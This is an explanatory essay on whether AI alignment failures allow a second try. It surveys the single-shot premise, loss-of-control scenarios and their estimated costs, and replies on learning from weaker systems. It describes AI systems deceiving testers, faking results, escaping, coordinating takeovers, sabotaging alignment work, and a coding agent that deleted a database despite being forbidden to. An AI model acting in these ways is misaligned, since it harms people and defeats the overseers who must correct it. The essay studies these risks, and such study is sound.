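# Recoverable and Unrecoverable AI Failures: How Much of the Risk Allows a Second Try

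## What makes an AI failure recoverable

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. A system that pursues other aims is misaligned. Misalignment in a weak system rarely does much harm. For example, a model cheats to get a high score on a test, someone notices, and the developer retrains it. Nearly all engineering relies on being able to fail and try again. People who study AI risk disagree about how long AI developers will be able to do this as systems grow more capable.

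Some think the chance to recover ends abruptly, because the first serious failure to align a sufficiently powerful AI would prevent any further attempt. The best-known defender of this view, called the single-shot premise, is the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) grants that people can retry many parts of the project. He points out that a shoe company can redesign its shoe as often as it likes but still gets only one attempt at becoming a successful startup. A reader commenting on the essay calls a try critical if "the act of trying is likely to prevent further attempts". An asteroid heading for Earth sets a deadline, but launching an interceptor at it is not a critical try if there is time to launch another after a miss.

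So the premise depends on the claim that the failure is unrecoverable. A failure is recoverable if people can afterwards stop the harm, repair what matters and correct the cause. They can then try again, even if the failure was severe.

### A ladder of failures

"AI failure" covers a very wide range. The examples below come from a survey by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The first happened, and the rest are scenarios that various authors have imagined.

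1. A contained incident: a coding AI wiped an entire production database although its instructions forbade any changes. People regained control easily.
2. A costly disaster: AIs that manage electricity grids impose longer and longer blackouts and lock out their human operators, until governments pull AI out of critical infrastructure.
3. A global catastrophe: an AI secretly prepares a contagious, lethal virus and releases it. To put a price on this scenario, Stix and colleagues assume that it kills between 2 and 2.8 billion people.
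4. Extinction: in a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, an AI silently infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray in mid-2030, and sends drones after the survivors.
5. Permanent disempowerment: people survive but lose, for good, any real influence over the future. The philosopher Leonard Dung compares this to what humanity did to chimpanzees.

Permanent disempowerment belongs in the same category as extinction because nobody could ever undo it, even though it need not kill anyone and could rank near the bottom by number of deaths. These two outcomes and a permanent collapse of civilisation make up the irreversible tail, the set of outcomes that allow no second try. The virus falls outside the tail if the survivors can rebuild.

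### Severity, persistence and the capacity to respond

Stix and colleagues separate two properties that talk of "how bad" a failure is tends to blur. Severity is how many people a failure affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. That has two components: the difficulty of keeping the AI from doing further damage, and the difficulty of halting the process it has already set off. (Switching off an AI does nothing to a virus that it released last week.)

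Persistence in this sense concerns only containment, and recovery requires more. Stix and colleagues compare containment to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which does not stand the fallen ones back up. A company that kept no backup may halt a rogue coding agent within a minute and still never get its data back. That loss is permanent but small, and the company can correct the cause and carry on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly distinguishes how widely a harm spreads from whether its victims can endure it. A genocide is terminal for the people it destroys, although it is local relative to the whole species.

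Whether an AI failure is recoverable doesn't depend on the event alone. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe a web of automated companies that comes to endanger everyone, forcing people to agree on when and how to shut it down physically. In the best case they succeed, but suffer decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. In the worst case humanity dies out before it can mount a coordinated defence. Stix and colleagues include both endings in their survey, classifying the first as survivable and the second as extinction. Which ending occurs depends largely on whether people manage to act together.

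Recovery depends on material capacity as much as on coordination. In the virus scenario from Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, designing a vaccine may be quick, but clinical trials and factory production take months or years, and the AI could release more viruses in the meantime. Spare vaccine factories would therefore make the same attack more recoverable. In another scenario, a security AI locks administrators out of American hospitals, ports and banks. Recovery is slow because staff are few and records are inaccessible, and the United States turns to foreign aid. That aid would not be available if the same failure hit every country at once.

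The worst case is a failure that destroys the means of repair. Yudkowsky's example is the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which NASA engineers had built to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent it a fix for a battery problem, and the fix accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. Engineers could normally have corrected such an ordinary bug by radio, but the lander could no longer receive anything, so the bug was permanent.

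### Existential catastrophe

Bostrom, who introduced the term existential risk, uses it for anything that threatens to cause the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or to permanently and drastically reduce that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but exclude a plague that kills a third of humanity and leaves the rest able to rebuild, because they classify outcomes by what remains possible afterwards, not by how much people suffer.

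Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that it is not completely clear what the term means, and surveys several rival definitions. One choice is whether to judge an event by its eventual outcome or by humanity's prospects at the time. Suppose that an AI seizes enough of the world's computers and weapons to cut humanity's chance of a good future from 90 per cent to 5 per cent, and that people then get lucky and overthrow it. If we judge by prospects on the day of the seizure, this was arguably an existential catastrophe from which humanity recovered, but if we judge by the outcome, it was not an existential catastrophe at all. Anyone who says that existential catastrophes are unrecoverable by definition is judging by the outcome, perhaps without realising it.

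### Loss of control and decisive strategic advantage

Policy documents more often use the phrase "loss of control", and they disagree about whether control can be regained. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) defines the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the Code. The definition does not mention regaining control. The Code lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk, but a loss of control does not need that feature to count as one.

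The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition said "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether a case counted if people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great expense. The 2026 wording includes such cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase. It also counts cases in which people cede control passively, or in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. The safety report's chapter on loss of control concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them.

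Read literally, the Code's definition covers the wiped database because nobody managed to direct the model reliably, but the safety report's definition does not, because regaining control was easy. (Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, since a systemic risk has to have a significant impact on the EU market.) Both definitions cover an AI that nobody can ever stop. Readers can therefore learn little about the chance of an irreversible failure from, say, a 20 per cent forecast of "loss of control" until the forecaster says which definition it uses. Even the safety report's stricter definition includes disasters that people eventually end.

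The single-shot premise depends on a narrower idea, the first critical try. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, ties this try to the moment, if it ever comes, when AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, meaning roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if they try. In the unilateral version, a single AI could take over without help from any other. An AI could hold such an advantage for years without using it. An AI that tries to take over before it has this advantage fails, perhaps after doing terrible damage, and the people who stopped it can learn from the attempt.

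### What a survey of scenarios found

Stix and colleagues divided the range of failures into three classes. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and their main example is human extinction. They took the threshold between Deviation and Bounded from the US Department of Homeland Security, which in 2011 treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The department's threshold for floods and earthquakes was $100 million, so the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the summary published with the survey, describes the taxonomy as approximate.

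To see where the literature falls on this scale, they reviewed 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies. They kept the passages that explained in causal detail how an outcome came about and that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, which left 40 scenarios. Of these, 12 had outcomes concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Class |
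|---|---|---|
| AI copies itself, steals money and bribes people to approve its code | $3 billion | Bounded |
| Email assistant leaves a population anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Bounded |
| Grid-managing AIs impose blackouts | $2.3 trillion | Bounded |
| Military AI sets off a conflict with China | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
| Security AI paralyses American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
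| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
| People shut down a web of automated companies | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
| AI releases a virus that kills 2 to 2.8 billion | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Strict |

Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded, four are Strict, and none is a mere Deviation. The counts reflect what authors chose to write about, and Stix and colleagues expressly decline to estimate how likely any scenario is, so the two-to-one ratio can't be read as the odds that a serious failure would be survivable. The last filter also distorts the mix. The harm from extinction is unusually easy to quantify, as they acknowledge, so extinction scenarios were more likely to pass than messier ones.

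More seriously, these prices count only the lives and wealth that exist today, and leave out the future that extinction would prevent. Stix and colleagues priced extinction by averaging an older estimate of $600 trillion with the world's total wealth of $487 trillion, and priced the virus at $50,000 per death. These figures make extinction about four and a half times as bad as the virus. On their logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, the virus scores roughly 96 and extinction 100, so the difference between a world that might recover and one that cannot is only about four points.

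They also used each scenario's single cost figure for both severity and persistence. They argue that harms that take longer to stop usually cost more, which is plausible for blackouts and recessions. But using one figure for both puts all 12 points on a diagonal line, so the chart cannot show a failure that is brief and devastating, or one that is mild and unstoppable. Those cases would show whether severity is a good guide to recoverability.

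Stix and colleagues left permanent disempowerment out of the chart because they found it too uncertain for their method. Yet two of the four extinction entries come from papers about disempowerment, by Dung and Carlsmith. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, and Carlsmith calls extinction "one salient route" to it, so the survey lists both under extinction. A future in which people live on in comfort while AI systems make every important decision might involve no economic loss.

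## The view that the decisive failure allows no second try

People learned to live with poisonous foods, car accidents, influenza and industrial disasters by suffering each many times and adjusting. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), argued that existential risks cannot be managed this way. "There is no opportunity to learn from errors," he wrote, so people must foresee new kinds of threat and pay to prevent them. They may not be able to rely on institutions and moral norms that developed in response to survivable disasters. Fear may also be a poor guide, since nobody has ever witnessed such an event.

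By definition, an existential catastrophe allows no second try, because it leaves nobody able to use the lesson. This is also true of asteroids and engineered plagues, and people might still learn enough from smaller, earlier failures to avoid the fatal one. The single-shot premise therefore needs a further argument about AI in particular, which Yudkowsky makes at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*.

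### One attempt with many parts

Yudkowsky's claim that there is no second try applies to the project of building superintelligence as a whole. Many of the steps allow errors, but he calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that the project does too. An army can lose a battle and learn from it, but its generals can't refight the war with a better plan once the country has fallen. France applied the lessons of the First World War in the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts it began building in 1929. It fell in 1940 after German troops came through the Ardennes forest, where the forts did not reach.

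A disaster that takes time can still rule out a second try if it unfolds faster than people can learn from its opening stages and rebuild their defences. Yudkowsky borrows the idea of gambler's ruin from probability theory. A gambler who stakes everything on each bet may win for a long time, but after one loss has nothing left to stake. Yudkowsky grants that some errors with a superintelligence might kill nobody, but claims that a sufficiently severe one would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

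### Why a repair mechanism is not enough

Developers might hope to correct a superintelligence after launching it, by retraining it or switching it off. The engineers of the Viking 1 lander similarly relied on being able to send fixes by radio, because they couldn't know which faults would appear on Mars. After six years, a fix they sent for the battery disabled the radio link. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, they had sent it in a hurry because a nickel-cadmium battery does not survive a complete drain. The engineers worked out where the lander's antenna might be pointing and tried to regain contact, but never succeeded.

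Throughout those six years, nobody could physically reach the lander to fix it. The radio link let engineers repair many faults remotely, but a fault in the link itself left them with no way to fix the lander. Yudkowsky compares the link to an aircraft's wings, which hold the aircraft up without making it any lighter, so it falls if they fail.

A superintelligence would be hard to repair because it could stop people from repairing it. An off switch is little use if the AI controls the computers that operate it. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the proposal that several superintelligences could keep one another in check. He expects them to strike a bargain that suits all of them and gives none of them a reason to spare the Earth. Even if the proposal would probably work, nobody would be left to try a different one if it failed.

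The Viking case shows that a repair mechanism can fail, but not that it is likely to. A lander with no radio link would have been worse off. To conclude that the one attempt will probably fail, Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that the safeguards around a superintelligence will be unreliable. He bases that reason on the evidence that developers can gather beforehand.

### Testing only what cannot kill you

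Developers can survive only those experiments in which the AI is too weak to kill them, and they must predict from these how a much stronger AI will behave. The stronger AI differs in its situation as well as its abilities. A weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it would lose a fight, and may behave well for that reason alone. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. Statistical guarantees don't help, because they hold only when the test conditions match the conditions of use.

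Space engineers face a milder version of this problem. NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months of weightlessness. Tests on Earth could not fully reproduce those conditions. NASA knew the relevant physics almost exactly, whereas developers understand the inside of an AI far less well. Yudkowsky therefore expects the move from today's models to a superintelligence to bring bigger surprises than the move from a vacuum chamber to a Mars mission.

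Yudkowsky thinks careful engineers succeed at projects without retries mainly by refusing the ones they don't understand. An aerospace engineer asked to apply NASA's safety procedures to a contagious virus that reverses ageing would say no, because those procedures can only make a sound design work reliably, and nobody has a sound design for such a virus. Yudkowsky thinks nobody has a sound design for superintelligence either, and that anyone with an engineer's caution would decline to build it with present methods. He doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that we lack a textbook from the future, full of simple solutions that actually work.

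### Whether a smaller disaster would come first

A warning shot is a survivable AI disaster or near miss that could prompt people to change course. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares answer "maybe". They are sure that a superintelligence would not provide one, because an AI able to kill everyone would not make the sort of clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last moment. Any warning would therefore have to come from a much weaker AI.

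Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the harm would grow in proportion to capability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon. Some abilities are worth almost nothing until they are nearly complete, and a takeover may depend on such abilities. Terrible accidents could still happen along the way, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine a terrorist using a fairly weak AI to make a devastating bioweapon. But they deny that a series of gradually larger misalignment disasters must come before the final one.

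Even if a warning comes, engineers have to find out what went wrong to learn from it. After fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to a silver-plated copper wire near a leaky coolant pipe. A door had worn away the wire's insulation. NASA could trace the cause because it understood every part of the spacecraft, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that AI developers respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without discovering what caused it. Their example was sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, which persisted months after reports had linked it to psychosis and suicide.

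### Whether people would respond

Governments might also draw the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that research to make viruses more dangerous continued largely unchecked after COVID-19, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak as its source. For a survivable disaster to put AI development on a safer course, several things have to go right:

- It has to happen, and early enough for people still to act on it.
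- It has to be visceral, so that people feel the harm instead of reading about it.
- It has to be sudden, because people get used to harms that build up gradually.
- It has to surprise people, since an event that they fully expected gives them no reason to change their minds.
- People have to blame AI, whether or not AI was really responsible.
- They have to want less AI development afterwards, and not more of it for defence.
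- Someone has to have a workable policy ready.

An AI-assisted pandemic would easily be visceral, sudden and surprising, but it might be hard to prove that AI was involved. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen need not carry any trace of the AI that helped to design it. The AI company might find the attacker's conversation with the AI in its records, if it kept them and was willing to tell anyone. Safety filters that failed to stop the attacker could also have failed to flag the conversation for storage. Even if investigators proved AI's role, the public might well respond by asking for AI-designed vaccines.

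Blame is easier to establish for a cyberattack on a power grid or pipeline. When attackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the rapid changes to their code were a clear sign of AI help. But people have expected such attacks for years, and the obvious remedy is to give defenders AI too. Anthropic made that argument in 2025, after discovering that attackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of an operation.

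Military uses are even less likely to turn people against AI. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, and Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 per cent. People who see machines destroyed in place of soldiers will want more machines. If AI-written software let one drone beat ten older ones, the losing side would probably rush to get the same software. The American military's Maven system, which uses AI to find targets, has grown to about 80,000 users since 2017, mostly out of public view and without any single event that shocked the public. Using robots to control a crowd in a rich democracy might cause such a shock, though people could blame the police instead of the AI developers.

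So it is quite plausible that no survivable disaster will bring an adequate correction. However, none of these cases involves a misaligned AI acting against its own developers, which is the failure the single-shot premise is about. If a company caught its model copying itself to outside servers, few people would doubt that AI was to blame, and building a more capable model would not be the obvious remedy. But people outside the field might not care, because nobody had been hurt.

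There is more reason for optimism about politics. According to *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, governments usually regulate in response to events, and an incident could open up discussion of pauses and compulsory oversight that had seemed impossible before. Governments may not need a disaster to act. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, cites nuclear weapons, which governments understood to be destructive before anyone had detonated one. AI similarly threatens politicians' own lives, which gives them a motive they lacked with most past hazards. A commenter on that post objected that people change their minds in response to visceral events rather than arguments, but added that a vivid fictional scenario might be enough.

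*The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* describes a gloomier scenario in which some intensive care patients die, possibly because of an AI. Many people don't believe the AI did it, others start debating end-of-life care, and the next such story worries the public less. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome depends on preparation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. A minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials wanted one beforehand.

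### How much earlier learning carries over

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay debated what "one-shot" means. One asked whether there is any extinction risk that wouldn't count as one-shot, since extinction is always irreversible. If they all count, the label adds nothing. Others answered that the label separates risks that involve a critical try from those that don't. Climate change mostly allows retries, because when one way of cutting carbon emissions fails, people can try another. Altering human genes on a large scale might not allow them, because a generation engineered to be unusually aggressive would help decide what the next generation was like.

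Most critics accept that AI will bring at least one critical try. They object that Yudkowsky's essay shows only that such problems can be hard. Its historical cases show that careful people can fail despite tests and partial experience, but not how far lessons from weaker AIs will carry over to stronger ones. Christiano and Carlsmith had earlier stressed how much people could learn from failures that kill nobody. Sam Marks, an AI researcher, argued that each new level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that people can lower it by working with the weaker AIs they already have. They can study alignment on those models, use them to do research and make society harder to attack. How much this helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time and how closely the next AI resembles the last. Marks expects the effect to be large, and Yudkowsky's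 essay did not change his mind.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he is asking whether people will learn enough from weaker systems, while critics keep answering whether they will learn anything. If Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, Bob misses the point by complaining that she ignores how sales help pay it. Yudkowsky did write in *AGI Ruin* that developers could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, although a commenter noted that the same list is extremely negative about what that information is worth. The defenders' reply clarifies Yudkowsky's question without answering it, and nobody in the discussion offers a measurement of how much of what people learn transfers from one level of capability to the next, or of how much would be enough.

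Daniel Kokotajlo comes closest to estimating the risk numerically. In the phrase "first critical try", he counts a try as critical if failure would be unacceptable, and as a first to the extent that it differs in important ways from everything before it. Sending astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely is hardly a first. He guesses a two-thirds chance of success for a single first critical try with AI, assuming no special problem beyond people's usual over-optimism. But he expects several such tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If there are *n* independent tries and each fails with probability *p*, humanity gets through them all with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1/3 and *n* = 2, that is 4/9, so failure is more likely than not. After accounting for secrecy, poor understanding and above all the race between companies,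 he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if the companies carry on with their current plans.

These are guesses, as Kokotajlo admits, and independence is a strong assumption. If methods that work on one generation tend to work on the next, the chance of getting through both is between four-ninths and two-thirds. Both Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky also think the series of tries could end, because a sufficiently capable aligned AI could align its own successors.

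Kokotajlo's distinction also suggests two precautions for developers. Realistic tests that the AI can't recognise as tests make the real situation less of a first try, and good monitoring makes it less critical because someone can catch the failure in time. He puts much of his remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. One commenter doubted that this would help for long, arguing that a company that catches one failure will keep going for fear of its rivals and then meet another.

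Gradual progress makes the final step to superintelligence safer only if the earlier steps reveal something about where the danger begins. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a writer who posts as lc argues that a safety method used on an old model never has to work on a superintelligence, because developers only need to handle the change from each model to the next. A commenter replied that danger might stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply once capability passes a threshold. Several models in a row could pass every test, and then one that was no bigger an advance than the others could be able to fake its results, tamper with the training of its successors and escape. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point about nuclear weapons. If you fear that one might ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help to set off one a tenth as powerful and then one two-tenths as powerful.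 Theory can sometimes provide information about a threshold without any test, and physicists now know that a bomb could never have ignited the atmosphere.

Having only one chance does not by itself make failure likely. Germany had only one chance at its 1940 invasion, and it succeeded. A single contest also gives the weaker side a better chance than a series would, since a player who wins 70 per cent of individual games will win about 84 per cent of best-of-five matches. But this comparison makes humanity's position look better than it is, because an AI whose first takeover attempt fails may get others, especially if nobody notices the attempt, whereas people who lose once may have no further chance.

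Another commenter proposed dropping the word "one-shot" and asking instead whether harm happens faster than people can correct it. In the simplest version, a failure is recoverable if people can notice that a system is going wrong and correct it before the damage becomes permanent. Viking's engineers noticed their error but had no way to correct it. NASA had no sensor that could detect the vapour in the Mars Observer. France underestimated how quickly Germany would move and overestimated how quickly its own army would.

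In this version, the dispute is about quantities that people can estimate and try to change. Better monitoring, for instance, shortens the time to notice a failure, and slower development leaves more time before the damage is permanent. Past engineering is an uncertain guide because a misaligned AI, unlike a leaking valve, might conceal what it is doing and interfere with attempts to stop it. Responding to a real emergency could therefore take much longer than it did in a drill.

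## The view that most failures leave room to respond

People who reject the single-shot premise tend to hold one of three views: that people can learn a great deal before the critical try, that they may never have to face one, or that a well-prepared society will absorb most of the harm whatever goes wrong inside the AI. They seldom claim that every AI failure will be recoverable. The three views are easy to confuse, but someone can accept any one of them and reject the others.

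### Learning before the critical try

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to *AGI Ruin* in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but says Yudkowsky often conflates this with a much stronger claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot. They already have toy models of alignment failures to practise on, interpretability standards they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer.

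In the half of his list that records agreements, Christiano sees a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. Once AI has a large impact, he expects it to transform the world beyond recognition within years, possibly months. In 2019 he thought humanity was about as likely as not to rise to such a challenge, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence.

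Christiano is hopeful because of what he expects less capable AIs to do first. Companies constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which should weed out any AI that hides its abilities. So before an AI can design the nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's stories, some earlier AI will have done something slightly less impressive. By then, Christiano writes, other AIs will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. In the second case, AIs that can double the pace of AI research should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly, and people can usually check research far more easily than produce it.

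Christiano himself points out a weakness in this argument. Engineers usually settle disputes by seeing what breaks, but a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to find out who was right about alignment until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but doesn't make the scientific problem much harder.

Sam Marks had privately written his own list of objections to *AGI Ruin*, and found that it largely matched Christiano's. One objection on both lists was that AIs may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to catch them and try again. Marks was more hopeful than Christiano about commercial pressure, because nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. That pressure applies to faults that customers notice. But Christiano also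 accepts that, above some level of capability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would behave well in training to preserve their influence, and customers would have no complaints about such AIs.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI that deliberately looks aligned would hide every other problem from its developers. Christiano answers that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. He says everyone dies if they fail to solve it, but solving it would let them see the other problems and work on them.

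A commenter on Christiano's post took a position between the two. Even if people learned everything they could from their experiments, they might prevent only the embarrassing failures. Failures nobody could have foreseen might still occasionally happen after AIs became able to do irrecoverable damage. The danger would then depend both on how much people had learned beforehand and on how long they had to live with such AIs before automated researchers solved alignment.

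### Whether gradual progress means more attempts

In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher William MacAskill complained that it skips the crucial period in which AIs go from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. He argued that during this period people could use vast amounts of AI labour to align the next models, and would learn much more about what the first superintelligences will be like. He would therefore break the problem into steps, in which people first align or control an AI slightly weaker than themselves, then work with that AI to align the next one, and so on. Yudkowsky has argued that a gradual ascent has little or no value because people still have to prevent a takeover on the first try, but MacAskill thinks this argument is misguided.

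In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argued that the premise that people get only one shot depends on a sudden leap in capability. She thinks they will have more than one if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. On her reading, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn anything about it from them.

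Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to MacAskill that the size of the steps matters little. Suppose a ruler tries to prevent a coup by giving a general only one new soldier a day. The army will still eventually be large enough for a coup, and tests of the general's loyalty before then are a poor guide to how the general will act afterward. Bensinger adds that the disaster in the book doesn't begin with a leap, since the AI stalls at around human-level ability. He also rejects the assumption that Collier attributes to the book, saying the book holds only that work on current AIs is insufficient.

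Bensinger doubts that AI assistants would close the gap. An AI too weak to notice that its goals differ from its developers' is probably too weak to do the research, and one that notices may have reason to sabotage the work. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that even so-called slow progress is so fast that people effectively get one shot, although they get plenty of obvious warning signs first.

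MacAskill answered that he can't see how anyone could be so confident that the work won't be sufficient. People will have help from AIs of nearly human ability, and they may also be able to buy time by restricting what those AIs can do or by making deals with misaligned ones. Bensinger expects an AI to break any such deal once it is strong enough to take over. MacAskill describes the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40 per cent, and he wants governments to have the option of slowing development down. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by MIRI's Max Harms, Collier wrote that she would agree that there is an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying, but she objects to the book's certainty.

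Gradual progress is therefore a good argument that failure isn't certain, but a much weaker argument that any particular failure will be recoverable. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who expects many attempts at aligning general AI before any AI can overpower humanity, suggested that "last try" would be a better name for the fatal attempt than "first try". That correction is fair, but people still couldn't undo the attempt.

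### Avoiding the critical try

Carlsmith asks whether people need to face a critical try at all, by which he means whether AIs will ever gain a decisive strategic advantage. AIs could hold such an advantage in four ways.

| Kind of advantage | AIs would take over if | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | one AI tried, without help from any other | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
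| Coordinated | a group of AIs tried together, and they are able to coordinate | Harder, though people can obstruct the coordination and depend less on AIs for defence |
| Short-term correlated | many AIs sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting the AIs off from one another is not enough |
| Long-term correlated | many AIs sought power over a long period, even without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to correct each case |

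Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever has a unilateral advantage, meaning the ability to kill everyone and take over by itself. But the obvious way to do this is to use other AIs. A company that fears a superintelligent hacker may need a superintelligent defender, and an army that faces AI weapons will want its own. This tends to create a coordinated advantage, in which the defending AIs have enough power between them to take over if they all join in.

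People might be able to monitor all communication between the defending AIs. They could also rely on AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own, ordinary software whose behaviour they can verify, or technologies that favour defence over attack. Even so, Carlsmith thinks it likely that some group of AIs will eventually gain a coordinated advantage if development continues unabated.

Takeovers by different AIs can be correlated even if the AIs don't coordinate. A war or a natural disaster could give many AIs the same opportunity at once, or one AI's visible bid for power could persuade others to make theirs. The closer together these events are, the less time people have to recover between them. Suppose an AI escapes from a laboratory in one country and starts copying itself, and an unrelated AI later does the same in another country. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have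 fully regained control before the second begins, but if they are a few days apart, people have to handle both at once.

Carlsmith also argues that irreversibility is worrying only in proportion to the chance of failure. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because if the water held a deadly poison, you could not learn from the mistake. People drink it anyway because the water is almost certainly safe. People also succeed at much harder things on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, usually by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

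The phrase "first critical try" tends to merge two claims. One is that people could not recover from a failure, and the other is that they can't practise well enough to make failure unlikely. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about AI comes from the second claim, in particular from the possibility that AIs will actively work against the tests. People also may not know when the critical try is happening.

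### Relying on institutions and resilience

Some researchers would focus mainly on limiting what an AI can do, whatever its motives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They describe the feared loss of control as happening in two steps, with greater capability giving AIs more power and more power leading to loss of control. Alignment research tries to prevent the second step by making powerful AIs safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can prevent the first step by stopping capable AIs from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

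Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a fraudster or a marketing department. Email filters, browser warnings and secure operating systems don't have to know, because they block the attack where it lands. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same sort of defence, such as hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity, would also protect people from a misaligned AI. For companies that deploy AI, they recommend methods from older kinds of engineering:

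- fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state
- circuit breakers, which stop a system once it crosses a set threshold
- giving each system access only to what its task requires
- making actions reversible

Several of these would have helped the company whose coding AI wiped its production database.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative in this sense. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled whether it would. No amount of observation now could similarly settle whether a nuclear war will happen in the next decade.

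Narayanan and Kapoor base this judgement largely on how organisations adopt technology. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone let it make important decisions. But a deceptive AI would pass these early trials, and they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can look inside the model and use other AIs to help catch it. That may be right, but their case then depends on the same progress in detecting deception as Christiano's.

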